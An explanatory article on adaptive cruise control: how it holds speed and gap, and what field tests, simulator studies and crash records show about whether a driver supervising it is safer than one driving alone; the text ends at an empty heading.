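# Adaptive cruise control studies and whether a supervised automatic system is safer than a driver alone

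## Adaptive cruise control and the driver who supervises it

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) controls a car's speed and its gap to the car ahead, while the driver steers and watches for situations the system cannot handle. Carmakers have sold it since 1995 (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*). It began as a comfort feature, but the gap to the car ahead also affects safety, and both the system and the driver can control that gap. The system gauges distance and closing speed better than a person does and does not tire, while the driver understands traffic and can brake much harder. Since the 1990s, researchers have asked whether the two together are safer than a driver without ACC.

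Adaptive cruise control (ACC) grew out of conventional cruise control, which works the throttle to hold a speed the driver has chosen. Conventional cruise control cannot detect traffic, so the driver has to brake for a slower car ahead. Braking switches the system off, and the driver has to switch it on again once the lane is clear.

### How ACC keeps its distance

The international standard for ACC, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), lists three inputs: the distance to vehicles ahead, the car's own motion and the driver's commands. A controller uses these to operate the throttle and brakes. University of Michigan engineers documented one early system in detail, including its equations, in *Intelligent Cruise Control Field Operational Test* (1998), a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

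A sensor in the grille of the Michigan cars sent out pulses of infrared light and timed their reflections to measure the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap was changing. The main beam reached about 150 m and swivelled on bends. A second, fixed beam covered the nearest 30 m to detect cars cutting in. Many later systems use radar and a camera instead.

The driver supplies a set speed and a time headway. Time headway is the gap divided by one's own speed, in seconds, so that

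gap = speed × time headway.

The Michigan cars had buttons for headways of 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0 s. Setting the gap in seconds rather than metres leaves the same time to react at any speed. At 1.4 s, the gap is 42 m at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and 21 m at half that speed.

With an empty lane ahead, the controller holds the set speed. With a slower vehicle ahead, it switches to holding the headway, and computes a new target speed many times a minute:

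target speed = speed of the car ahead + (actual gap − desired gap) / T.

T is a constant that sets how quickly the car responds. The engineers chose 11 s because a smaller T would have required harder braking than the car could deliver, and they judged the response with a larger T "objectionably long and unnatural". Suppose the car ahead is doing 25 m/s and the driver has chosen 1.4 s, so the desired gap is 35 m. If the actual gap is 57 m, the target speed is 25 + 22/11 = 27 m/s, and the ACC car keeps closing in gently. If another car cuts in at 25 m/s and leaves a gap of only 24 m, the target drops to 24 m/s and the ACC car falls back. The target never exceeds the set speed, and when the lane clears the car accelerates back to it.

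Safety depends a good deal on how hard the system can slow the car. The Michigan system could not apply the brakes. It slowed the car by easing off the throttle, at about 0.05 g (1 g is 9.8 m/s²), or by changing down a gear, at about 0.07 g. Later systems can brake, up to a limit. The Toyota system that Moeckli, Brown and colleagues (2015) modelled in *Evaluation of Adaptive Cruise Control Interface Requirements* could brake at up to 0.3 g, and it sounded an alert when harder braking was needed.

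A car braking at a steady deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to lose a closing speed v. If it is closing on slower traffic at 10 m/s, it needs about 73 m at 0.07 g and 17 m at 0.3 g. If the vehicle ahead is standing still and the ACC car is doing 30 m/s, it needs 153 m even at 0.3 g. The Toyota sensor had a range of 400 feet (122 m), so even if it had reacted at once to a stopped car, which it did not do, the ACC car would still have hit it at about 13 m/s.

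Besides time headway, which measures the margin available if something happens, the studies use time to collision, which measures how urgent the situation already is. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. Two cars 42 m apart, both travelling at 30 m/s, have a headway of 1.4 s, but their time to collision is undefined because the gap is not shrinking. If the leading car slows to 24 m/s, the headway at that moment is still 1.4 s, but the time to collision is 7 s.

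### What ACC leaves to the driver

The Michigan system was designed to ignore everything moving at less than 30% of the car's own speed, including stopped cars. Roadsides are full of fixed objects that return an echo, and a system that reacted to all of them would constantly brake unnecessarily.

The system also had trouble on bends because its beam followed the curve the car was already in and could not anticipate the next one. On curves with a radius of 500 m or less, the sensor might lose the car ahead or lock on to one in the next lane. Rain, snow, spray and mud reduced the sensor's range, and past a certain point the system sounded a buzzer, lit a warning and let the car coast until the driver took over. The system could not handle hard braking by the car ahead, for the reason already given, and it worked only above 35 mph.

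Current systems have closed some of these gaps. ISO (2018) distinguishes limited-speed systems from full-speed-range ones, which can follow a car down to a standstill. But the standard requires them to stop only behind a vehicle they were already tracking. ACC is "not required to react to stationary or slow moving objects", and ISO's draft for the next edition of *Intelligent transport systems* keeps that sentence.

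*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, shows how one manufacturer used this latitude. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, ACC can brake for a stationary vehicle at speeds below 65 mph if the sensors detect it with enough confidence. Above 65 mph, it does not respond to a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the investigators that at long range the sensors might mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and that braking suddenly without cause endangers the traffic behind. The Michigan engineers gave the same reasoning almost thirty years earlier. The owner's manual warns that ACC is not a crash avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph rule. Drivers may not work out such limits for themselves.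 In the study by Moeckli and colleagues, only two of the 24 ACC owners knew that their own car's system did not detect stopped vehicles.

### Emergency braking and the levels of automation

People often confuse ACC with automatic emergency braking (AEB), partly because the two can share sensors. ACC does part of the driving for as long as it stays on, whereas AEB brakes only when a collision is imminent and works even when ACC is off. In *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Mueller does not count AEB as automation because it helps only for a moment before returning full control to the driver.

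The usual scale for automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body:

- Level 0: the driver does all the driving. A Level 0 car can still have AEB.
- Level 1: the system does one part of the driving continuously. ACC belongs here.
- Level 2: the system steers and controls speed and gap together, and the driver must keep watching the road. This is partial automation; ACC plus lane centring is the common form.
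- Level 3: the system drives and watches the road under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when it asks.
- Level 4: the system drives without any human help, but only in certain places or conditions.
- Level 5: the system drives anywhere. No such car exists.

AEB complicates every comparison between ACC and a driver alone. In the 1990s, a driver without ACC had no automatic braking either. Today nearly every new car in the United States brakes by itself in an emergency. Mueller reports that by 2023 all twenty carmakers in a voluntary agreement had put AEB on at least 95% of their new light vehicles. A federal rule will require more capable systems from September 2029, though the regulator wants to postpone that to 2031. A study therefore has to make clear whether the driver alone has AEB.

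### The worry about supervision

A recurring concern in this research predates ACC. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can worsen the problems with human operators that it is supposed to remove. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

People are bad at monitoring a system when little happens. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour under those conditions. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. An automatic controller may also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. The operator must judge whether the automation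 is working properly, even though it is there because it does the work better than the operator.

Taking over is difficult because skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long spell of monitoring, the expert may be a novice again, and will have to take over just when something unusual has happened and the process needs a better-than-average operator. The operator will also lack a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. The last of the ironies is that the most reliable systems may require the most human training, because they so rarely need a human to take over.

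ACC only partly fits this picture. The driver still steers, which requires looking at the road and making a correction at least every three seconds, according to work that de Winter and colleagues cite. That makes it hard for the driver to stop paying attention as a plant operator might. Loss of practice is also less of a problem, at least for controlling speed and distance, because people still drive manually much of the time. About 60% of the miles in the Michigan test were manual.

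In other ways the car is the harder case. Plant operators can train on simulators, whereas a car buyer gets a manual. A plant operator may have several minutes to think, but a driver approaching a stopped car at 30 m/s from 122 m away has four seconds. Bainbridge did not trust people to take over in failures that fast. She held that the response had to be automatic and reliable, and that if this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant should not be built. AEB is the closest a car has to such a response, but it is not yet reliable in her sense. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of AEB to react to a stationary car when approaching it at high speed at night.

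### Four ways to study it

Much of the evidence comes from driving simulators. Moeckli and colleagues used one at the University of Iowa that has a real car body inside a moving dome 24 feet across, with a projected view all the way round. In a simulator, an experimenter can put every participant through the same critical event, in which the driver must act to avoid a collision, without anyone getting hurt. The experimenter can also freeze the scene and ask what was around the car, to test situation awareness. But a simulator cannot easily reproduce how rare critical events are on the road. The Iowa participants met fourteen staged events in about half an hour, far more than in the uneventful watching that worried Bainbridge, and they knew that a crash would have no real consequences.

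On a test track, drivers feel a real car slow down, while the researcher controls what happens and when. However, researchers cannot stage the most dangerous events, and people on a closed track tend to expect that something will happen.

In a field operational test, researchers lend equipped cars to ordinary drivers and record what they do. In the Michigan test, 108 volunteers each drove one of ten Chrysler sedans for two or five weeks between July 1996 and September 1997, with ACC disabled for the first week as a baseline. This kind of study shows how people use a system in everyday driving, and it can reveal effects nobody thought to look for. Its weakness is that drivers choose when to switch ACC on. Some volunteers used it for less than 20% of their miles at suitable speeds and others for nearly all of them, so miles driven with and without ACC also differ in traffic, road and driver.

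Field tests are also far too small to measure crash rates. The volunteers drove 114,044 miles, 35,033 of them with ACC on, and had no crash while using it, but crashes are so rare that this proves very little. NHTSA acknowledged that measuring safety directly would require data from almost full deployment. Koziol, Inman and colleagues (1999), who assessed the same test independently in *Evaluation of the Intelligent Cruise Control System*, therefore used substitutes such as headway, braking force, response time and close calls, and fed these into a simulation of rear-end crashes. The projection is reliable only if the link it assumes between close calls and crashes is accurate.

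Police reports and insurance claims cover real crashes, from far more driving than any experiment could fund. Analysts typically compare cars that have a system with cars of the same model that lack it. But the records seldom show whether the system was on at the time, and a car with ACC usually has AEB and other safety equipment too, so it is hard to tell which of them accounts for any difference in crashes. Better data would have to come from the cars themselves, but the United States has no federal requirement for cars to record what their partial automation was doing before a crash. The NTSB found that this information remains inconsistent and inaccessible to police, investigators and even manufacturers.

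## When a supervised system beats an unaided driver

A driver supervising ACC may react worse in an emergency than one driving unaided, yet still crash less often, because ACC has handled most situations before they became emergencies. The crash rate depends on how many hazards the car meets, how many ACC handles, and how often the driver misses the rest, and no single kind of study measures all three.

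### The crash-rate formula

A hazard here is any situation that ends in a crash unless the driver or the car responds in time. ACC covers some kinds of hazard, such as a slower car ahead in the same lane. It does not cover others, such as cross traffic or a pedestrian stepping into the road. The miss rate is the share of hazards to which the driver fails to respond in time. For an unaided driver without emergency braking,

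crash rate = (covered hazards + uncovered hazards) × miss rate.

With ACC on, it becomes

crash rate = (covered hazards × share ACC fails to handle × supervisor's miss rate) + (uncovered hazards × supervisor's miss rate) + crashes from hazards the system creates.

The supervisor's miss rate appears twice because it can differ between hazards ACC normally handles and those it leaves to the driver. When ACC fails to slow for a car ahead, the driver has to notice that the system is not doing something it normally does. Drivers have to watch for pedestrians with or without ACC, so ACC affects that miss rate only if it changes how closely they watch the road.

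As a hypothetical example, suppose a car meets 100 covered hazards per million miles and an unaided driver misses 1 in 1,000 of them. That makes 0.1 crashes per million miles. Now suppose ACC handles 95 of the 100, and the supervising driver misses 1 in 100 of the other five. The crash rate falls by half, to 0.05 per million miles, even though the supervising driver is ten times as likely as the unaided driver to miss a hazard they have to handle.

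If there are also 100 hazards per million miles that ACC does not cover, the unaided driver misses 1 in 1,000 of these too, but the driver with ACC has relaxed a little and misses 1 in 500.

| Crashes per million miles (invented) | Unaided driver | Driver supervising ACC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 covered hazards | 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.10 | 5 × 1/100 = 0.05 |
| 100 uncovered hazards | 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.10 | 100 × 1/500 = 0.20 |
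| Total | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The supervised system now loses. A twofold deterioration did more harm than a tenfold one because it applied to 100 hazards instead of five.

The table leaves out the hazards that ACC creates. Suppose it brakes sharply for no reason 200 times in a million miles, and the driver behind fails to stop once in every 4,000 of those times. That adds 0.05 crashes, as many as ACC prevented among the hazards the table covers. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a rule for deciding whether a person or an automatic system should detect failures. It weighs each one's probabilities of missing a failure and raising a false alarm by the consequences of those errors and how often failures occur. Real hazards are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can mean a lot of needless braking, which is why Ford limits its ACC's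 response to stationary vehicles at high speed. Counting crashes also ignores their severity, and a bump from behind usually does less damage than running into a stopped car at 30 m/s.

### The break-even point

On covered hazards alone, ACC breaks even when the share it leaves to the driver, multiplied by the supervisor's miss rate, equals the unaided miss rate. The miss rate can therefore rise by a factor of up to

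1 / share of covered hazards ACC leaves to the driver.

If ACC leaves the driver 5% of the hazards it covers, the supervising driver can miss hazards 20 times as often as an unaided driver before the advantage disappears. If it leaves 1%, the factor is 100. A driver who normally misses 1 in 1,000 hazards can get at most 1,000 times worse, by missing every hazard. So once ACC leaves fewer than 1 in 1,000 covered hazards, the supervised system handles covered hazards better than that driver would unaided, even if the driver misses every one that ACC leaves.

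Short of that point, a better ACC does not guarantee fewer crashes. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that supervision becomes more difficult as automation matures, because people respond nonlinearly to its failure rate. They were writing about people supervising self-driving prototypes in road tests, but the argument also applies to the formula. Suppose ACC improves from handling 95 of the 100 covered hazards to handling 99. The driver now has to step in a fifth as often. If the driver's miss rate when stepping in is needed goes from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5, crashes per 100 covered hazards rise from 0.05 to 0.20, twice the unaided driver's rate. These numbers are also invented, and experiments would have to show whether real drivers deteriorate so steeply.

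The driver's miss rate can rise much less on uncovered hazards. In the example, ACC prevents 0.05 crashes on covered hazards, so the driver can have at most 0.05 more crashes on uncovered ones before the benefit is gone. That allows the miss rate there to rise by half, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 667. Even a flawless ACC would prevent only 0.10 crashes, and doubling the miss rate on uncovered hazards would cancel that benefit. In general, the largest tolerable proportional rise in the miss rate is the number of crashes ACC prevents on covered hazards divided by the number an unaided driver has on uncovered ones.

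The total can also fall while some people face more risk. If the miss rate on uncovered hazards rises only to 1 in 800, the supervised total is 0.175, which is below 0.20, but crashes with pedestrians and cross traffic go up by a quarter. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that the public may reject such a trade-off, and quotes another researcher's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians.

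### Hazards that are hard for both

So far the five hazards that ACC leaves have been no harder for a person than the other 95. That is a convenient assumption and probably a wrong one. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked through the same problem for software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays before a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. If reader and machine failed independently, the chance that both miss a cancer would be the product of their separate miss rates. But some X-rays are hard for everybody, so the product needs a correction:

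chance both miss = machine's miss rate × reader's miss rate + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the two tend to fail on the same X-rays, and negative if each is good where the other is weak. They point out that a program could be very useful if it caught the cancers readers find hardest, even if it did much worse on most of the others.

Strigini and his co-authors also doubted that readers behave in the same way with the machine as without it, so they proposed a more general formula:

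chance human fails = (chance human fails when machine succeeds × chance machine succeeds) + (chance human fails when machine fails × chance machine fails).

The first product matters for X-rays because a reader can overrule a correct mark. It should be close to zero for ACC because the car slows down without waiting for the driver to agree. The second product is the covered-hazard part of the crash-rate formula.

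Heavy road spray blinds both sensors and people. Suppose that all five hazards that defeat ACC occur in spray, and that an unaided driver already misses 1 in 100 of them but only 1 in 1,900 of the other 95. The unaided total is still 0.1 crashes. A supervisor who misses 1 in 100 of the five is now no worse than an unaided driver in the same conditions. But the break-even factor falls from 20 to 2, because those five hazards account for half of the unaided driver's crashes. The break-even factor therefore depends on the share of the unaided driver's crashes that arise from the hazards ACC leaves, which may be much larger than their share of all hazards.

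ACC may ignore a stationary car on a clear day, but an unaided driver who is looking ahead will seldom hit one. Drivers supervising ACC can therefore get a good deal worse at avoiding stationary cars before the added crashes outweigh those ACC prevents elsewhere. An experiment on ACC failures needs a control group of unaided drivers who meet the same event, because comparing drivers supervising ACC with the average driver on an average hazard would exaggerate or understate the effect of supervising.

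### A field test that used this arithmetic

Najm, Stearns and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of an Automotive Rear-End Collision Avoidance System*, came closest to filling in such a formula with real data. They evaluated a system that combined ACC with a forward collision warning, which alerts the driver but does not brake. Sixty-six people each drove a test car as their own for four weeks, the first with the system disabled. The evaluators counted conflicts, meaning situations in which the driver has to act promptly to avoid a crash. They identified these from time to collision and closing speed, with thresholds taken from track tests in which drivers braked or steered at the last moment. They then defined

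effectiveness = 1 − exposure ratio × prevention ratio.

The exposure ratio is the rate of conflicts per kilometre with the system divided by the rate without it. The prevention ratio is the chance that a conflict ends in a crash with the system divided by the chance without it. These correspond only roughly to the share of hazards that ACC leaves to the driver and the factor by which the driver gets worse at handling them, because the evaluators also counted conflicts that ACC resolved by braking. The break-even condition has the same form, with the prevention ratio able to rise to 1 / exposure ratio before the system loses its safety advantage.

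Drivers met more conflicts in the first half of their distance with the system than in the second. Najm and colleagues attributed this to learning and experimenting, possibly including deliberate tailgating to set off the warning, and based their main results on the second half. In that half, the conflict rate was 21% lower than in the first week, an exposure ratio of 0.79. Drivers could therefore have become about 27% worse at resolving conflicts before the benefit disappeared. That is far below the factor of 20 in the invented example. One reason is that ACC was on for only 36% of the distance people drove with the system available, as Ference and Najm (2005) reported in *Overview and Evaluation of the Automotive Collision Avoidance System Field Operational Test*. Another is that conflicts were some seventeen times as frequent per kilometre below 25 mph as above 35 mph, and the system was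 mostly inactive at those low speeds.

The drivers do not seem to have become worse. Najm and colleagues compared when drivers began to respond in 108 combinations of situation, speed and severity, and found a difference in six. Their threshold was loose enough that about 16 differences would be expected by chance if all 108 combinations had enough data. Crashes were too rare to count, so the evaluators simulated them. They estimated that the system would prevent 6 to 15% of rear-end crashes, with a margin of error from 3 to 26%. When the calculation used travel speeds from crash reports, more than four-fifths of the benefit came from encountering fewer conflicts.

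This result is limited because most of the conflicts were mild, with peak braking below 0.25 g on average, and ACC could often have handled them by itself. Similar responses in mild conflicts are weak evidence about severe ones, where the driver has to take over. The estimate also covers only rear-end crashes, which made up about 29% of crashes involving light vehicles. Preventing a tenth of them would remove roughly 3% of all crashes, and a 4% increase in all other kinds of crashes would cancel that reduction.

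### What each kind of study can estimate

An experiment with a staged failure estimates one number in the formula, the supervisor's miss rate once ACC has failed. ACC fails for every participant by design, so the experiment cannot measure how often such failures happen on the road. In many such experiments, drivers using ACC respond later or crash more often than unaided drivers in the same event. This is evidence about performance after a failure, and it must be multiplied by the frequency of such failures on the road before it is evidence about overall risk.

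Small samples also make rare misses hard to detect. If the true miss rate were 1 in 100 and thirty people each met one failure, there would be a 74% chance that none of them missed it. Experimenters therefore stage events severe enough for a fair number of people to crash. This makes differences visible, but a ratio of crash rates from a very hard event may not hold for the easier failures that drivers usually meet.

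Studies of where drivers look, or how hard they are working, give less direct evidence about crashes. They bear on both of the supervisor's miss rates, but nobody can reliably convert glances away from the road into missed hazards. *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* (Lennox, Scully and colleagues, 2024), a review by researchers at the consultancy Exponent, found that behavioural studies of partial automation gave mixed results, while every statistically significant crash result pointed to lower risk. It concluded that behavioural studies need cautious interpretation. Another explanation, consistent with the formula, is that drivers do pay less attention but crashes fall anyway because the automation handles enough to compensate. Crashes may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to the automation.

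Crash records could in principle capture all three parts of the formula, which makes them the most relevant evidence. But they don't separate the parts, so a low crash rate might reflect a capable system, careful owners, safer roads or better headlights. Comparing cars with and without the system also dilutes its effect, because the equipped cars' miles include driving with the system off. A system that cuts crashes by 20% while it is on, and is on for a tenth of the driving, lowers the car's overall rate by about 2%, which is very hard to distinguish from chance. Counting only miles with the system on avoids this dilution, but drivers use these systems mostly on highways, where crash rates are lower, so analysts have to correct for the type of road.

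The choice of which crashes to count can remove part of the formula without anyone noticing. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted rear-end crashes only when the car under study hit the one in front. That suits a test of whether a system prevents such crashes, but it leaves out crashes in which ACC brakes needlessly and the car behind runs into it. Najm and colleagues' conflicts have the same gap because they involved only the vehicle ahead.

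### The choice of comparator

Whether a supervised system beats an unaided driver can depend on whether the unaided driver has AEB. Cicchino's figures for the Nissan Rogue, an SUV, show this well because Nissan sold it with several combinations of equipment. The table gives the rate of rear-end crashes per mile on limited-access highways, adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and sex. A value of 1 means no difference.

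| Equipment on the Nissan Rogue | Compared with cars without AEB | Compared with cars with AEB only |
|---|---|---|
| AEB only | 0.51 | 1 |
| AEB and ACC | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| AEB and partial automation | 0.38 | 0.74 |

Cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) had 54% fewer rear-end crashes than cars with none of these aids. They had 10% fewer than cars with AEB but no ACC, with an uncertainty range from 31% fewer to 18% more. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of ACC therefore came from the emergency braking sold with it.

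Cars with partial automation had 26% fewer crashes than cars with AEB alone, but something else about the cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the difference, even on highways. Cicchino found a larger gap, 43%, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use the system and it can prevent few crashes. She wrote that without this check, it would have been easy to conclude that the system was reducing crashes.

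AEB changes the invented example in a similar way. Suppose it prevents half of the unaided driver's crashes on covered hazards, leaving 0.05. That equals the supervised figure, so ACC without AEB no longer has an advantage. A car with ACC also has AEB, and if AEB halves the crashes that get past both ACC and the supervisor, the supervised figure drops to 0.025 and ACC regains its advantage. However, ACC and AEB can share sensors, so a stopped car that ACC fails to recognise may not trigger AEB either. If AEB prevents none of those crashes, the supervised figure stays at 0.05, the same as for the unaided driver with AEB. The covariance that Strigini and colleagues described applies to two machines as much as to a machine and a person.

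Koopman and Widen call one version of this problem a risk subsidy. In their hypothetical case, automated vehicles have a fatality rate 10% below that of the existing fleet, but the whole gain comes from AEB, which many older cars lack. Turning the automation on makes the car more dangerous, but still safer than the existing fleet. They cite an adjusted estimate by Goodall in which cars with one such feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off. Lennox and colleagues, however, corrected later figures for type of road and found fewer crashes with it on. Nearly all new cars now have AEB, so for someone choosing one, the relevant comparison is with a driver who has AEB. For an owner deciding whether to switch ACC on, the comparison is with the same car on the same road with ACC off.

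The comparison also depends on which drivers and roads it includes. Koopman and Widen note that an average human record includes driving by drunk people, in snow and in cars with outdated safety equipment. In Pennsylvania, the fatality rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A new car on a good road in fair weather could beat the average human record even without its automation.

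The remaining comparison is with the automation alone, which has little practical meaning for ACC because ACC cannot steer. If the driver in the invented example did nothing, the five covered hazards that ACC fails to handle and the 100 uncovered ones would cause 105 crashes per million miles. Any supervisor would look good by comparison, even one who does worse than an unaided driver.

The comparison becomes informative when the automation can drive by itself. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven by Waymo's self-driving cars around Phoenix, nearly all of them in 2019 and with a trained operator ready to take over. The cars had 18 contacts with other road users or objects. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the software would have done otherwise, and these simulations predicted 29 more contacts.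 On that estimate, the operators prevented about 60% of the contacts that the automation would have had alone. The figure depends on Waymo's own models of how other people would have reacted, and it describes professionals whose whole job was to monitor the car. It also does not establish that operator and software together were safer than an ordinary driver, because the count includes every touch, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, and ordinary drivers rarely report such slight contacts.

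## Speed, following distance and braking with ACC

The crash-rate formula takes the number of hazards as given, but drivers affect that number. Going faster or following more closely turns more ordinary events into hazards, and ACC can change both habits. Some of the change is a direct effect of the system, as when the car holds a 1.4 s gap because the driver selected that setting. The rest is behavioural adaptation, a change in how people drive because a system is present, beyond what the system itself does. Drivers adapt, for example, when they set a higher speed than they would have held with the pedal, or wait longer before braking.

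Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2020), in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, describe several explanations for why drivers might change their behaviour. Older explanations are based on risk. One is that people who feel safer drive less carefully, which offsets some of the added safety. Another, called risk homeostasis, is that drivers adjust their driving to keep risk at a level that suits them. If this were strictly true, they would cancel the benefit of any safety device they noticed. Newer explanations focus more on drivers' feelings, their trust in the system and their beliefs about what it can do.

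Adaptation can also add to a system's benefit. Many drivers in the Michigan field test of 1996–97 valued the slight tug they felt when ACC slowed the car, because it drew their attention to a slower car ahead. But the Michigan report for NHTSA also raises the possibility that some drivers relied on the tug and watched the road less.

A simple case shows how the direct effect and the adaptation combine. Two cars are travelling at the same speed v. The first one brakes, and the second brakes equally hard after a delay of t seconds. During the delay the second car covers an extra v × t metres, so the cars do not touch as long as

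gap > v × t, which is the same as time headway > t.

If ACC lengthens the headway from 0.8 to 1.1 s, the driver has 0.3 s more to react. A driver who has relaxed and brakes 0.2 s later than usual still has 0.1 s more margin than without ACC, but one who brakes 0.5 s later has 0.2 s less. The energy in a crash also rises with the square of speed, so driving 5% faster increases it by about 10%.

### Faster and closer in the simulator

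An early and much-cited warning came from Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis (1998), in *Behavioural adaptation to driving with an adaptive cruise control (ACC)*. They tested four groups of drivers in a simulator, who differed in how fast they said they liked to drive and how well they said they could ignore distractions. Their driving in the simulator matched what they had said. With ACC, participants drove faster, had smaller minimum headways and braked harder.

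Driving style made little difference to these changes, which also appeared in people who did not usually drive fast. (Rudin-Brown and Parker later found, on a test track, that some effects of ACC were worse among thrill-seekers.) Most participants liked the system very much, but Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis thought the changes were undesirable enough to call for caution about its safety.

Minimum headway is the shortest gap to the car ahead during a drive. A driver using ACC can keep a comfortable distance for twenty minutes and still record a shorter minimum than an unaided driver, if they let ACC close in on a braking car before they intervene. The same delay could also lead to harder braking.

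### Longer gaps on the road in Michigan

Of the 108 Michigan volunteers, 84 had a car for two weeks and 24 had one for five weeks. Conventional cruise control still worked during the first week, so the baseline was not purely manual. The engineers therefore separated manual driving from driving with either kind of cruise control in most comparisons. None of the cars had emergency braking.

| Michigan field test | Manual driving | ACC on |
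|---|---|---|
| Most common headway above 55 mph | 0.8 s | 1.1, 1.5 or 2.1 s, depending on the setting |
| Median gap when following one car for at least a minute above 55 mph | 25 m | 42 m |
| Miles per brake application above 35 mph | 4 | 20 |
| Miles per near encounter above 35 mph | 13 | 32 |
| Average deceleration when braking at 55–85 mph | 0.093 g | 0.101 g |
| Mean speed when above 55 mph | 65.5 mph | 67.8 mph |

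Headway differs greatly between manual driving and ACC. When driving manually, drivers spent about a third of the time at headways below 1 s, the shortest setting ACC offered. They also spent about half as much time with a time to collision below 8 s when using ACC as when driving manually.

In the report for NHTSA, the engineers sorted the 108 drivers into styles by how fast and how closely they drove. When driving manually, 25 were "hunter/tailgaters", who drove fast and followed closely. With ACC on, none were. Six of the 25 now drove fast but kept their distance, and 14 went along with the traffic. This was mostly because the system would not follow as closely as a tailgater does. These drivers could have pressed the accelerator to get closer, but they did not. They still preferred short gaps, though, driving 71% of their high-speed ACC miles on the closest setting, and ten of them used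 ACC for less than 100 miles.

Younger drivers mostly chose the closest following-distance setting, and drivers in their sixties mostly chose the farthest. Across all drivers, the closest setting accounted for about 40% of the ACC miles above 55 mph and the farthest for a quarter.

Other drivers cut in more often when ACC kept a longer gap. Above 55 mph the engineers counted 1,198 cut-ins in front of cars using ACC, about one every 27 miles. On average the other driver moved into the middle of the gap, which reduces a headway of 2.1 s to about 1 s. That is still longer than the 0.8 s that people most often kept when driving without ACC. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Evaluation of Intelligent Cruise Control System* (2001), ACC could also reduce road capacity if drivers used the 2 s setting.

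### Less braking, but harder

With ACC on, drivers braked a fifth as often per mile, but slightly harder on average. This is partly because ACC handled many mild conflicts by easing off the throttle, so the conflicts that drivers had to brake for were more serious. The average would have risen even if drivers had responded to each conflict as before. Drivers braked fewer times with ACC on than with it off at every level of severity. Of the 145 times a driver braked at more than 0.25 g on average, 45 began with ACC on, even though at highway speeds people drove more miles with ACC than manually.

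A comparison with conventional cruise control gives better evidence of adaptation. Drivers braked about twice as hard when switching off ACC as when switching off conventional cruise control. The engineers suggested that drivers using conventional cruise control know from the start that they must act, because it never slows for traffic. ACC may resolve the conflict, so they suggested that its drivers wait to see whether it will, and have to brake harder if it does not. In 10 to 15% of cases, the headway had fallen to half the chosen setting or less (at most 0.5 s on the 1.0 s setting) by the time the driver braked.

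The engineers were cautious about this explanation because drivers used the two systems on different roads and in different traffic. It does fit the drivers' aim of keeping ACC on for as long as they could. In at least 16 of the 22 hard brakings that began while ACC was following a car, the car ahead was slowing down. A later system that can brake would resolve more of these conflicts by itself, but the engineers pointed out that drivers might also learn to wait longer if the system braked harder.

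*Safety Benefits Estimation of an Intelligent Cruise Control System* (1999) used the Michigan data to estimate that rear-end crashes on US freeways would fall by about 17% if every vehicle had the system. The estimate is based on simulations of two situations that lead to such crashes. It depends on comparing manual miles with ACC miles, and the drivers had chosen when to use ACC.

### Did ACC make people drive faster?

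Cars in the Michigan test went 2.3 mph faster with ACC on than in manual driving, counting only speeds above 55 mph. This difference is weak evidence of adaptation, because people switched ACC on where traffic was already moving fast. A better test compares the same people before and after they got ACC, whether or not it was switched on. The engineers made this comparison for the 24 drivers who kept a car for five weeks.

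| Mean speed of the five-week drivers | First week, without ACC | Fifth week, with ACC available |
|---|---|---|
| All roads | 58.2 mph | 59.0 mph |
| Interstates | 66.2 mph | 66.5 mph |
| Arterial streets | 45.1 mph | 45.4 mph |

The NHTSA report concludes that ACC raised speeds somewhat, mainly on freeways, but the averages only weakly support this. Average speed rose by 0.3 mph on interstates and by the same amount on arterial streets, where people seldom used ACC. Most of the rise over all roads must have come from roads other than interstates. The distribution of speeds on interstates did shift towards higher values, so some people may have driven faster while others slowed down.

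The increase in speed is small, even if ACC caused all of it. A rise from 58.2 to 59.0 mph adds about 3% to the energy in a crash, and the rise on interstates adds less than 1%. Speed can also rise without anyone wanting to go faster. People slow down more than they need to behind a slower car and may be late to speed up again, whereas ACC returns to the set speed by itself. The drivers felt that they drove fastest under manual control.

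### Two later tests

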